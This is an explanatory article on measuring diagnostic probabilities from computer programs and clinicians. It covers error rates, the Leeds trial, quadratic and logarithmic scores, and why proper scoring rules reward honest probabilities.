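# Measuring how good diagnostic probabilities are: scoring rules for computer systems and clinicians

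## Diagnoses stated as probabilities, and what error rates leave out

A first examination seldom settles which disease explains a patient's complaints. Several diseases remain possible, some much more likely than others, and a doctor who writes down only one leaves out how likely the rest are. Since the late 1950s, researchers have built computer programs that take in a patient's symptoms and give a probability for each disease on a list. Language models can now do the same. Judging these probabilities is harder than marking an answer right or wrong. If a program gives a 70% probability of appendicitis and the patient turns out to have something else, that one case does not show that the probability was wrong.

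Suppose a 25-year-old woman has had abdominal pain since yesterday, and only three conditions could explain it: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), and non-specific abdominal pain, the label doctors use when they find no cause. A program gives appendicitis 72%, non-specific pain 24% and cholecystitis 4%. These are her *diagnostic probabilities*, the probabilities, summing to 1, that a program or doctor gives to one patient's possible diseases. A surgeon operates and finds an inflamed appendix, so appendicitis is her *actual disease*, the one that the best available evidence finally shows she has.

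The traditional way to grade the program is to check whether the disease it gave the highest probability is the one the patient has, ignoring the other probabilities. The *non-error rate*, also called accuracy, is the share of patients for whom the two match. The program was right about this woman, and it would have counted as equally right if it had given appendicitis 40% and each of the other two diseases 30%.

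### Where the early programs got their numbers

Most of the early systems relied on Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities when new evidence comes in. The calculation starts from how common each disease is among patients of this kind. It multiplies that share by how often people with the disease show each of the patient's symptoms, and then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. With invented numbers, the woman's probabilities come out like this:

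| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain | Cholecystitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the disease | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| How often it causes tenderness low on the right | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| How often it causes loss of appetite | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product of the three | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Product divided by the total, 0.25 | 72% | 24% | 4% |

Before the examination non-specific pain was the best guess, at 60%. Two findings were enough to put appendicitis well ahead.

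The third row gives the frequency of appetite loss among all patients with the disease. Strictly, it should give the frequency among those who also have the tenderness, since the two symptoms may go together. Using the simpler figure treats symptoms as unrelated to one another within each disease, and applying Bayes' theorem this way is called *independence Bayes*. It leaves far fewer probabilities to estimate. *A Causal Bayesian Model for the Diagnosis of Appendicitis* (Schwartz, Baron and Clarke, 2013) covers six diseases and 19 symptoms. If each symptom is simply present or absent, independence Bayes needs 19 probabilities for each disease, while a complete description needs 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287, which no hospital has the records to estimate.

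But the assumption is hard to believe. Loss of appetite and nausea occur together in appendicitis more often than they would by chance, because both come from the same disturbance of the gut, and a program that multiplies their probabilities as if they were separate clues counts one clue twice. Schwartz and colleagues cite simulations from 1983 in which the assumption left the order of the diseases unchanged but made probabilities above one half too high and those below one half too low. A non-error rate depends only on which disease comes first, so it would not be affected by this fault.

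### The Leeds trial

The best-known early test of such a program took place at the General Infirmary in Leeds in 1971 and was published the following year. Over eleven months, a team of surgeons and computer scientists followed 304 patients with acute abdominal pain. They entered the findings from the first examination by the registrar, a mid-grade doctor, into the computer, and they withheld its output from the clinicians so that it wouldn't influence treatment. The final diagnosis usually came from an operation. For the comparison, the team used the most probable of seven disease categories as the computer's diagnosis.

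The computer was right in 279 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%, and the registrars, whose findings the computer had used, were right in 77.0%. The gap was widest for appendicitis, where surgeons worry most. The computer identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis, while the senior clinicians identified 75. It mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis six times, compared with 27 times for the senior clinicians. If anything, the comparison favoured the senior clinicians, who often arrived hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

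Accuracy results like these became the field's standard measure. *Computer Aided Diagnosis* (Wardle and Wardle, 1978) compared the accuracy of each type of model with that of clinicians, and put the typical gain from using a computer at about 10 percent. News coverage still reported accuracy when Microsoft published results in October 2026 for MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reported that it correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult published cases, against about 36% for doctors who could look things up. One of the five simulated doctors keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases throughout, but the reported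 accuracy depends only on the final answer.

### What a non-error rate hides

Two programs might agree on the leading disease for each of 100 patients and be right about 80 of them. The first always gives that disease a probability of 51%, and the second always gives it 99%. Both have a non-error rate of 80%, but a surgeon who reads 51% will probably order another test, while one who reads 99% may well operate. For 20 patients, the second program gives a probability of 99% to a disease they do not have. The first program's probabilities are also misleading, because its leading diseases are correct 80% of the time, far more often than the 51% it states.

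The non-error rate is flawed because it changes only when the probability of the actual disease crosses a threshold. When only two diseases are possible, raising that probability from 49% to 51% turns a failure into a success, although nobody would treat the patient differently. Raising it from 51% to 99% does not improve the rate at all.

How the remaining probability is divided among the other diagnoses also matters. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, invented a patient with chest discomfort for whom a program gives 52% to acid reflux, 18% to muscular pain, and 30% in total to three dangerous conditions (a threatened heart attack, a clot in the lung, and a tear in the aorta). Reflux is correct as the most likely label. But with the paper's made-up event rates, about 56 in 1,000 such patients would die or suffer cardiac arrest within 30 days, compared with 1 in 1,000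 people who really have reflux. Anyone told only "reflux" will use the lower figure. If the other 48% had all gone to muscular pain, the label would still have been reflux, but the patient would have been quite safe.

The Leeds trial could compare the computer with the clinicians only on the diseases they named, because the team did not ask the clinicians how certain they were. The team thought it unjustifiable to make doctors stop and contemplate mathematics in an emergency. They did report that the computer gave the eventual diagnosis an average probability of 84.7%, and they took this to mean that when the computer was wrong, it usually ranked the right disease second. The average does not establish this, because it would still be 84.7% if the eventual diagnosis received an average of 92.3% in the 279 correctly classified patients and zero in the other 25.

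Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, ran a program called Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions and found the final coded diagnosis correct in 86.5% of them. They also had it give a probability, after every test, to each of 12 diseases and to "none of these". One patient with pain in the upper abdomen had a clot in the lung. From the history alone, the program gave the clot a probability of 5% and cholecystitis 89%, although surgeons had already removed the patient's gallbladder. The probability of a clot rose to 45% after a scan of the abdomen and to 96% after a scan of the chest. An error rate would count the first assessment as one error, no worse than a narrow miss, and the last as one success.

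Across all admissions, the actual disease ranked first in this list of probabilities in 93.3% of completed work-ups, while the coded diagnosis was correct in 86.5%. Much of the shortfall in the codes came from cholecystitis, which the program often coded as gallstones without inflammation. The program's non-error rate for the same patients therefore depends on which output is counted.

Some studies use a more lenient count, which credits a program if the actual disease appears anywhere on a short list. This count ignores both the probabilities and the order of the list. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test in which AI models give four possible diagnoses with probabilities, treats this omission as serious. It argues that a model that lists the right disease but gives high confidence to implausible ones is not equivalent to a model that concentrates its probability on the right disease and sensible alternatives.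 Several of the models tested distributed their confidence badly even when their list contained a plausible diagnosis.

### Habbema, Hilden and Bjerregaard

The first systematic answer to these problems in medicine came from a group at Erasmus University in Rotterdam and the University of Copenhagen, in a series of five papers. In the first, *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*, Habbema, Hilden and Bjerregaard (1978) observed that researchers had put great effort into building probabilistic programs and much less into ways of evaluating them, and that error rates captured one aspect of performance "in a rather crude way". In the second, Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard (1978) asked whether diseases given a 90% probability really occur nine times out of ten. In the third, Hilden and colleagues set out scoring formulas that vary continuously with the probabilities, and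 contrasted them with the non-error rate. The fourth, in 1981, dealt with the harm that follows from wrong treatment. In the last, *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis V. General Recommendations*, Habbema, Hilden and Bjerregaard (1981) picked out the simplest and most informative tools. The running example came from the Copenhagen Acute Abdominal Pain Study. Bjerregaard and Hilden had already worked with Danish colleagues and two of the Leeds investigators to try the Leeds system on Copenhagen patients.

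The opening paper stays close to familiar methods. It includes a diagram for three diseases, a triangle with one disease at each corner. Each patient is a point, and the closer the point is to a corner, the higher the probability of that disease. The woman with probabilities of 72%, 24% and 4% would be fairly close to the appendicitis corner, and a patient with one third for each disease would be in the centre. The triangle keeps the exact probabilities, but it cannot show a fourth disease.

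For longer lists Habbema and colleagues used three tables, each of which sorts the probabilities into categories and compares them with the actual diseases.

The *forced classification* table puts every patient under the disease with the highest probability, however slim the lead. The non-error rate comes straight from this table. The *classification with doubt* table requires the highest probability to pass some cut-off before it counts as a confident diagnosis, and sets the uncertain patients apart. The *exclusion* table starts from the other end and lists the diseases whose probability is so low that the program has in effect ruled them out. Four invented patients show how the tables differ, with illustrative cut-offs of 80% for a confident diagnosis and 5% for exclusion:

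| Probabilities: appendicitis / non-specific pain / cholecystitis | Actual disease | Forced classification | Classification with doubt | Diseases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 / 24 / 4 | Appendicitis | Right | Doubt | Cholecystitis |
| 51 / 46 / 3 | Non-specific pain | Wrong | Doubt | Cholecystitis |
| 97 / 2 / 1 | Non-specific pain | Wrong | Confident and wrong | Non-specific pain (the actual disease), cholecystitis |
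| 8 / 90 / 2 | Non-specific pain | Right | Confident and right | Cholecystitis |

Forced classification counts two errors in four patients and treats them alike. The table with doubt separates the patient at 51%, about whom the program was unsure, from the patient at 97%. The exclusion table also shows that the program had ruled out the second patient's actual disease, which is the mistake most likely to stop a doctor from looking further.

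This is an improvement, and Habbema and colleagues thought the three tables together gave a good first impression of a system but were not enough for a complete analysis. The cut-offs still separate similar probabilities and group quite different ones together. A leading disease at 79% falls under doubt and one at 81% does not, while 81% and 99.9% count the same. In the exclusion table, a disease at 4% and a disease at 0.01% are both "excluded", although the first should turn up in one in 25 such patients and the second in one in 10,000. The cut-offs are also a choice. If 70% were enough for a confident diagnosis, the first patient in the table would move from doubt to success without any change in the program.

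Finer categories would lose less information, but many would contain too few patients. With seven diseases, the forced table already has 49 cells, and only four of the 304 patients in the Leeds series had diverticular disease. Dividing each cell further would leave most cells empty or nearly empty. A formula that uses each probability directly needs no cut-offs and includes every patient.

### What the setup takes for granted

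All of these measures assume that each patient has exactly one of the diseases on the list. Schwartz and colleagues point out that people commonly have two diseases at once, and that treating one while ignoring the other can do serious harm. They kept the assumption anyway, reasoning that a patient would hardly ever have more than one of their six diseases at the same time. That seems reasonable for sudden abdominal pain in a young adult, but much less so for an elderly patient with heart failure and pneumonia. One can add combinations to the list as separate entries, but seven diseases make 21 possible pairs, most of them too rare to estimate.

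An incomplete list of diseases causes a different problem. Eight of the Leeds patients had conditions that the program did not cover, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a ruptured spleen. For these patients, the program could only divide its probabilities among seven diseases that none of them had. The team counted these eight as failures, along with two patients whose findings the clinicians could not agree on. Excluding all ten raises the computer's non-error rate from 91.8% to 94.9%, but the team rightly preferred the lower figure, because hospitals also see patients whose diseases are not on the list. An entry for "none of these", as in Decision2Care, lets a program assign some probability to unlisted diseases as a group, but it does not show the doctor which one to look for.

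The measures also require knowing which disease each patient actually had. In Leeds, surgery settled most diagnoses, which was one reason for choosing abdominal pain, but the team still had to leave out a patient whose appendicitis remained in doubt after the operation. The main difficulty is non-specific abdominal pain, which accounted for 149 of the 304 patients. The and label means only that doctors looked and found nothing that needed surgery, and in Leeds it even covered a few urinary infections. Ravn-Christensen, Qvist and colleagues (2019), in *Pathology is common in subsequent visits after admission for non-specific abdominal pain*, note that about a third of people admitted to hospital with abdominal pain go home with this label, and that later visits often reveal a disease. If a program gave such a patient a 40% probability of gallbladder disease, the estimate would seem too high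 at discharge but reasonable if the disease were found six months later.

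## How the main scores are calculated

Two systems assess the same patient, who must have one of three diseases. System A gives the diseases probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and system B gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Both favour the first disease, so their non-error rates will be the same, however many patients of this kind they assess. A *scoring rule*, a formula that turns the diagnostic probabilities and the actual disease into one number, can distinguish between the systems.

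The simplest rule uses only the probability that the system gave to the actual disease. If the patient has the first disease, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5. If the patient has the second, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.3. The mean over all patients is the *average probability for the actual disease*, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The 84.7% that the Leeds team reported for its computer was an average of this kind.

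Suppose four such patients arrive, and each system gives all four the same probabilities as before. Three have the first disease and one has the second. System A averages (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.575, and system B averages 0.45.

The average probability given to the actual disease is easy to understand, which is a major advantage, but it treats every percentage point alike. A program that gives the actual disease 90% in one patient and 10% in the next has the same average as a program that gives it 50% both times, although the first program has badly misled the second patient's doctor. The average is also not a *proper* score, because a system can raise it by overstating the probability of its leading disease.

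### The quadratic score

Glenn Brier defined the quadratic score in 1950 to grade weather forecasts, and many authors call it the Brier score. To calculate it, write 1 for the actual disease and 0 for each of the others, subtract these from the stated probabilities, square the differences and add them up:

quadratic score = Σ (pⱼ − dⱼ)²

where pⱼ is the probability given to disease j, and dⱼ is 1 if the patient has that disease and 0 otherwise. If the first disease is the actual one, the two systems score

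A: (0.7 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14

B: (0.5 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

Lower scores are better, so A has the better score. If the patient has the second disease, A scores 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14 and B scores 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78. A now does worse because it gave the second disease a lower probability than B did and the first disease a higher one.

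A perfect forecast scores 0. The worst possible score is 2, which a system gets when it gives a probability of 1 to a disease the patient does not have (Ohmann, Thon and colleagues, 1986, *Upper Gastrointestinal Tract Bleeding*). A system that gives the actual disease a probability of 0 and two wrong diseases 0.5 each scores 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. *Predicating Predictivity*, an essay on grading forecasts, is therefore slightly too harsh when it puts the penalty at 2 whenever the actual outcome had a probability of 0.

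The same essay gives a second way to write the score, which makes it easier to interpret. The squared difference for the actual disease is (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p + p². Every other disease contributes its own p². Collecting the squares gives

quadratic score = 1 − 2 × (probability of the actual disease) + (sum of all the squared probabilities)

The squared probabilities sum to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 for A and 0.38 for B. The formula gives A a score of 1 − 1.4 + 0.54 = 0.14 if the patient has the first disease and 1 − 0.4 + 0.54 = 1.14 if the patient has the second, as before.

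The sum of squares is fixed before anyone knows the diagnosis. It is smallest when a system spreads its probability evenly and reaches 1 when the system puts everything on one disease, so subtracting it penalizes a system for being definite. The penalty is 0.54 for A and 0.38 for B, a difference of 0.16. Because the score doubles the probability given to the actual disease, A scores at least as high as B only if it gave that disease at least 0.08 more. When the first disease is the actual one, A gave it 0.2 more, so A scores higher by 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24.

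Many medical papers use a smaller version of the Brier score for a single yes-or-no question. *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori* (Dankwa, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) compares five statistical methods for estimating the probability that someone is infected with a stomach bacterium that can cause cancer, based on blood measurements of antibodies to 12 of its proteins. Its Brier score squares the difference between that probability and the outcome, and runs from 0 to 1. The full version also squares the difference for "not infected", which is always equally large, so the score is twice as high. An infected person who was given a 70% probability of infection adds 0.09 in the smaller version and 0.18 in the full one. Readers who compare Brier scores from two papers need to check which version each used, because a program that always gives 50% scores 0.25 in the smaller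 version and 0.5 in the full one.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is ln p, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual disease. It is 0 when that probability is 1, and it becomes more negative as the probability falls. Halving the probability always subtracts 0.693, so a drop from 80% to 40% lowers the score as much as a drop from 2% to 1%. Dividing the probability by ten subtracts 2.303.

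For systems A and B, the three scores come out as follows:

| Actual disease | Probability given to it (A / B) | Quadratic score (A / B) | Logarithmic score (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.14 / 0.38 | −0.357 / −0.693 |
| Second | 0.2 / 0.3 | 1.14 / 0.78 | −1.609 / −1.204 |
| Third | 0.1 / 0.2 | 1.34 / 0.98 | −2.303 / −1.609 |

Some authors, including Dankwa and colleagues, drop the minus sign, so the score runs from 0 upwards and lower values are better. In machine learning, this version is usually called log loss.

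Over the four patients described earlier, A has a mean logarithmic score of −0.670 and B has −0.821. These scores are easier to interpret after undoing the logarithm, which gives probabilities of 0.51 for A and 0.44 for B. Each of these probabilities is a geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four probabilities given to the actual diseases. The ordinary means were 0.575 and 0.45. The difference between the two kinds of mean is larger for A because its probabilities for the actual disease varied more, and one low value reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary mean.

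When three of the four patients have the first disease, A does better on all three scores. If two had the first disease and two the second, A would still have the better average probability (0.45 against 0.40), but B would have the better quadratic score (0.58 against 0.64) and the better logarithmic score (−0.949 against −0.983).

### What each score leaves out

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the disease the patient actually has. Suppose one program gives three diseases probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, another gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, and the patient has the first disease. Both programs get a logarithmic score of −0.693. Their quadratic scores, where lower is better, are 0.5 and 0.375. The first program does worse because it put all its remaining probability on a single wrong disease.

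People disagree about whether a score should depend on how probability is divided among the wrong answers. In *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, Bickel (2007) calls a score local if it depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, and cites a 1966 proof that the logarithmic score is the only proper score with this property when there are more than two possible answers. (With two answers the question does not arise, since the probability of one fixes the probability of the other.) One advantage of a local score is that it should be easier to understand, because a simple chart of score against probability covers every case, however many diseases are on the list.

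Another argument for the local property is that, without it, a system can score worse despite giving the actual disease a higher probability. Suppose one program gives the actual disease 40% and a single wrong disease 60%. Its quadratic score is 1 − 0.8 + 0.52 = 0.72. A second program gives the actual disease 38% and each of two wrong diseases 31%. Its quadratic score is 0.58, which is better. The first program does slightly better on the logarithmic score.

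For diagnosis, the quadratic score's ranking of these two programs seems more sensible, because the first would have led the doctor to pursue a particular wrong disease, while the second would have kept all three under consideration. However, the quadratic score reflects how unevenly the remaining probability is spread, but not which diseases received it. If a patient with chest discomfort has acid reflux, a program that gave the other 48% to muscular pain gets the same score as one that gave it all to a clot in the lung.

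The two scores also differ greatly in how they treat confident mistakes. Take again the two programs that are right about 80 of 100 patients, one always at 51% and the other always at 99%. If only two diseases are possible, so that the remainder always goes to the other one, the averages are:

| | Program that says 51% | Program that says 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Non-error rate | 80% | 80% |
| Average probability for the actual disease | 0.506 | 0.794 |
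| Quadratic score | 0.488 | 0.392 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.681 | −0.929 |

The overconfident program does better than the other program on the quadratic score but worse on the logarithmic score. The difference comes from the 20 patients whose actual disease received a probability of 1%. Because the quadratic score cannot exceed 2, each of these patients has a score of only 1.96, and the very low scores of the other 80 patients more than offset this. On the logarithmic score, each of the 20 has a score of 4.61, nearly seven times that of a patient whose actual disease received 51%.

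If the second program raises its stated probability from 99% to 99.99% and makes the same 20 mistakes, its quadratic score barely changes, from 0.392 to 0.400, while its logarithmic score nearly doubles, from −0.929 to −1.842. Dankwa and colleagues list as known faults that the quadratic score responds too little to changes in extreme probabilities and that the logarithmic score responds too much to negligible differences between small probabilities. They used the Brier score as their main measure and also reported the logarithmic score and a measure of how well each method ranked infected people above uninfected ones.

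The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% probability of disease may not be negligible to a doctor deciding whether to order another test. But a study of a few hundred patients is too small to distinguish the two with any confidence, and under the logarithmic score, one or two patients can determine the study's whole result.

### A probability of zero, and the repair

If a patient turns out to have a disease to which the program gave 0%, the program's score for that patient is minus infinity, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Its average score is then minus infinity too, even if it was perfect for 999 other patients. The penalty is partly justified, since a probability of 0% means that the disease is impossible, and a single case is enough to refute that. But it makes the average useless for comparing programs, because any two programs with one such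 patient each get the same average, however different they are otherwise.

Programs also give probabilities of zero for poor reasons. Ohmann and colleagues used independence Bayes to find the source of bleeding in the upper digestive tract. They estimated the frequency of each symptom in a disease as the proportion of past patients with the disease who had the symptom. If none of them had it, the estimate is zero. Because the method multiplies the estimates together, the disease's probability is then zero for any new patient with the symptom, whatever the other findings suggest. A symptom that occurs in 5% of people with a disease will be absent from all the records in a sample of 20 such patients about 36% of the time. Rounding can also produce a zero, as when a program prints 0.4% as 0%.

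Ohmann and colleagues avoided the problem with a modified logarithmic score, for which they cite the third of the 1978 papers in *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*. It first replaces each probability p by

w(p) = (1 − e)p + e

where e is a small number, 0.01 in their case. This turns 0 into 0.01 and 0.5 into 0.505, and leaves 1 as it is. No value is ever zero, so every logarithm is finite.

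The score must include more than ln w(p) for the actual disease, because that term alone does not give the published values. For four diseases, Ohmann and colleagues report a maximum of 0, a minimum of −4.56, and −1.26 for a system that gives each disease 25%. The term alone gives −4.61 for the minimum and −1.36 for the system with equal probabilities. The proof Bickel cites also implies that the term alone could not be a proper score, because it depends only on the probability given to the actual disease and is not the plain logarithm. Under it, a program could improve its expected score by rounding its smallest probabilities down to zero.

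A fuller formula reproduces all three published values. It is a reconstruction from them and from the definition of w, so the original may look different on paper:

modified score = Σ w(dⱼ) ln w(pⱼ) − Σ w(dⱼ) ln w(dⱼ)

The first sum includes every disease on the list. The weight on each logarithm is w(1) = 1 for the actual disease and w(0) = 0.01 for each of the others. The second sum is the best value the first can reach, and subtracting it gives a perfect forecast a score of 0.

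For a system that gives each of four diseases 25%, the calculation goes like this:

1. Each probability becomes w(0.25) = 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.2575, and its logarithm is −1.357.
2. The weights add up to 1 + 3 × 0.01 = 1.03, so the first sum is 1.03 × (−1.357) = −1.397.
3. The second sum is 1 × ln 1 + 3 × 0.01 × ln 0.01 = −0.138.
4. The score is −1.397 + 0.138 = −1.259, which rounds to the published −1.26.

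The score is worst when a system gives 100% to a wrong disease. The actual disease contributes ln 0.01 = −4.605. The wrong disease contributes nothing, because ln 1 = 0, and the remaining two contribute 0.01 × (−4.605) each. The sum is −4.697, and subtracting −0.138 gives −4.559, or −4.56. Ohmann and colleagues add that a simpler expression using only the actual disease's probability comes close to the full score. This fits the reconstruction, in which the other diseases together have a weight of only 0.03.

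With three diseases and e = 0.01, system A scores −0.298 if the patient has the first disease and −1.504 if the patient has the second. System B scores −0.619 and −1.111, respectively. All four scores are somewhat closer to zero than the plain logarithms, but the order of the two systems stays the same.

The drawback of the repair is that very small probabilities become hard to tell apart. Reducing the probability given to the actual disease from 1% to 0.1% lowers the plain logarithmic score by 2.30, but lowers the modified score by only about 0.59. Going from 0.1% to zero lowers the modified score by only about 0.09 more. The worst possible modified score is (1 − e) ln e, whatever the number of diseases, so the choice of e limits the penalty for a confident mistake. Changing e from 0.01 to 0.001 would move the worst score from −4.56 to −6.90. No value of e is mathematically correct, so anyone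 who reports a modified score has to report e with it.

### Shapiro's accuracy coefficient

Shapiro (1977), in *The Evaluation of Clinical Predictions*, graded rheumatologists' forecasts with a measure called the accuracy coefficient. Shapiro describes it in the summary as "based on probability assigned to outcomes that occur", which could equally mean the logarithmic score or the average probability assigned to the actual disease.

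Later papers make it much more likely that Shapiro's score was logarithmic. Harrell and Lee, in *Using Logistic Model Calibration to Assess the Quality of Probability Predictions*, cite Shapiro as a source for the logarithmic scoring rule. They add that their own version gives zero to a forecaster who always states the overall frequency of the event, whereas other authors gave zero to one who always says 50%. The stroke researchers Zagoria and Reggia (1983), in *Transferability of Medical Decision Support Systems Based on Bayesian Classification*, assessed a program on 100 patients with "a new linear accuracy coefficient". Calling a linear coefficient new also hints that Shapiro's was not linear.

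None of this fixes the exact formula. For a yes-or-no outcome, one version that fits the descriptions is the average of

1 + log₂ p

where p is the probability given to what actually happened and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2. It is 1 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and 0 for one who said 50%. An outcome that had received 70% scores 0.49, and one that had received 20% scores −1.32. If this is roughly what Shapiro used, the coefficient is the logarithmic score on a different scale. It would put any group of doctors in the same order, and it would have the same trouble with a probability of zero.

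### Patients with more than one disease

When an elderly patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, there is no one probability whose logarithm could serve as the score.

The usual way round this is to treat each disease as its own yes-or-no question. The program states how likely it is that the patient has heart failure, then separately how likely pneumonia is, and the probabilities need not sum to 1. Each one gets a two-outcome score. For the quadratic score this is the squared difference from 1 if the disease is present and from 0 if it is absent. For the logarithmic score it is ln p if the disease is present and ln (1 − p) if it is absent. With invented probabilities for the elderly patient:

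| | Probability | Present? | Squared difference | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 | ln 0.8 = −0.223 |
| Pneumonia | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 | ln 0.6 = −0.511 |
| Clot in the lung | 0.1 | No | 0.01 | ln 0.9 = −0.105 |
| Total | | | 0.21 | −0.839 |

In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues tested QMR-DT, an internal medicine program whose output would suit a scoring rule. For each disease, it estimates the probability that the patient has it, whatever else the patient has. They also ran a version that assumed a patient has only one disease at a time. They did not use a scoring rule. QMR, the older program they wanted to compare it with, ranked diseases without giving probabilities, so they could compare only how high each program ranked the correct disease. They used only 23 teaching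 cases, each with one disease, and left harder cases for a later study.

When a patient can have only one disease, scoring each disease separately leaves the quadratic score unchanged, because the squared differences are the same. The logarithmic score does change. If the patient has the first disease, system A now scores ln 0.7 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 = −0.685 instead of −0.357, and B scores −1.273 instead of −0.693. The score now also depends on the probabilities given to the two absent diseases, so it is no longer local. *Predicating Predictivity* also includes this version and notes that it is still proper.

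The average squared difference over a long list of diseases can be misleadingly low. If a program covers 500 diseases and the patient has one, a program that gives every disease 0% has an average of 1/500, or 0.002. A total for each patient, or a separate score for each disease, is harder to misread.

Scoring each disease separately also ignores whether diseases tend to occur together. Two programs might each give heart failure 50% and pneumonia 50%. The first gives a 50% chance of both diseases and a 50% chance of neither, while the second gives a 50% chance of each disease alone. If the patient has both, the programs get identical scores, although the second gave that combination a probability of zero.

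## Why a score must reward honest probabilities

A doctor believes a patient has a 70% chance of having appendicitis and a 30% chance of having non-specific pain. The doctor knows a colleague will score these probabilities later, and wants the best possible score. Whether writing down 70% for appendicitis is the best strategy depends on how the colleague calculates the score.

Suppose the score is the average probability given to the actual disease, and a doctor believes a patient has a 70% chance of appendicitis. Stating 70% scores 0.7 if the patient has appendicitis and 0.3 otherwise, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Claiming 100% scores either 1 or 0 and raises the expected score to 0.70, so the doctor does better by pretending to be certain.

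Under the quadratic score, where lower is better, honesty costs 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42, while claiming 100% costs 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.60. Pretending now makes the expected score worse. The same doctor's expected results for a few possible statements are:

| Stated probability of appendicitis | Average probability (higher is better) | Quadratic score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Non-error rate (higher is better) |
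|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.504 | 0.492 | −0.685 | 0.70 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.580 | 0.420 | −0.611 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.660 | 0.500 | −0.765 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.600 | −∞ | 0.70 |

A scoring rule is *proper* if stating the probabilities you believe gives an expected score at least as good as stating any others, and *strictly proper* if it always gives a better one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back to at least 1952 and the name to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. The idea reached diagnosis ten years after that paper, when the third paper of *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis* argued that scores for diagnostic probabilities should be proper.

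### The proofs for two diseases

Let q be the probability of appendicitis that the doctor believes, and p the one the doctor states. The expected quadratic score is

q × 2(1 − p)² + (1 − q) × 2p² = 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the doctor cannot change it. The term before it is zero when p = q and positive for any other p, so only an honest probability minimizes the expected score. Claiming 100% instead of 70% raises the expected score by 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, from 0.42 to 0.60 in the table. For the two-outcome version, which is half as large, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the expected increase as e² for an error of size e, whether the stated probability is too high or too low.

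For the logarithmic score, the expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / (p(1 − p))

This is positive while p is below q and negative once p is above it. The expected score therefore climbs until p reaches q and falls afterwards, so it has a single peak, at the honest answer. (If the doctor is certain, with q = 1, the expected score is just ln p, which is highest at p = 1.)

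The same algebra shows that the average probability rewards exaggeration. Its expected value is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), or (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p, which is a straight line in p. The line slopes upwards whenever q is more than one half, so even a doctor who thinks appendicitis only slightly more likely than not gets the best expected score by stating 100%.

### Proper, but not strictly

The last column of the table has the same number in every row. A doctor who believes a disease is 70% likely will name the right disease 70% of the time by stating any probability above 50%, and only 30% of the time by stating any probability below 50%. The non-error rate is proper because no other stated probability scores better than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because 51% and 99% score just as well as 70%.

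Accuracy has even this limited property only when the cut-off is 50%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a program for women with ovarian tumours, for whom doctors often recommend more extensive surgery once the probability of cancer reaches 10%. Suppose an evaluator counts a classification as correct if the program states a probability above 10% and the woman has cancer, or below 10% and she does not. For women whose true probability is 20%, a program that honestly states 20% will be correct 20% of the time, while one that states 9% will be correct 80% of the time. Accuracy is therefore improper at this cut-off, because it gives the higher score to the program that would deny these women the more extensive surgery. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that all such classification measures are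 improper at clinically relevant cut-offs other than 50% or the overall frequency of the disease.

Measures that use only the order of the probabilities have a milder fault. The best known is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% needed for surgery.

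### Why the modified logarithmic score stays proper

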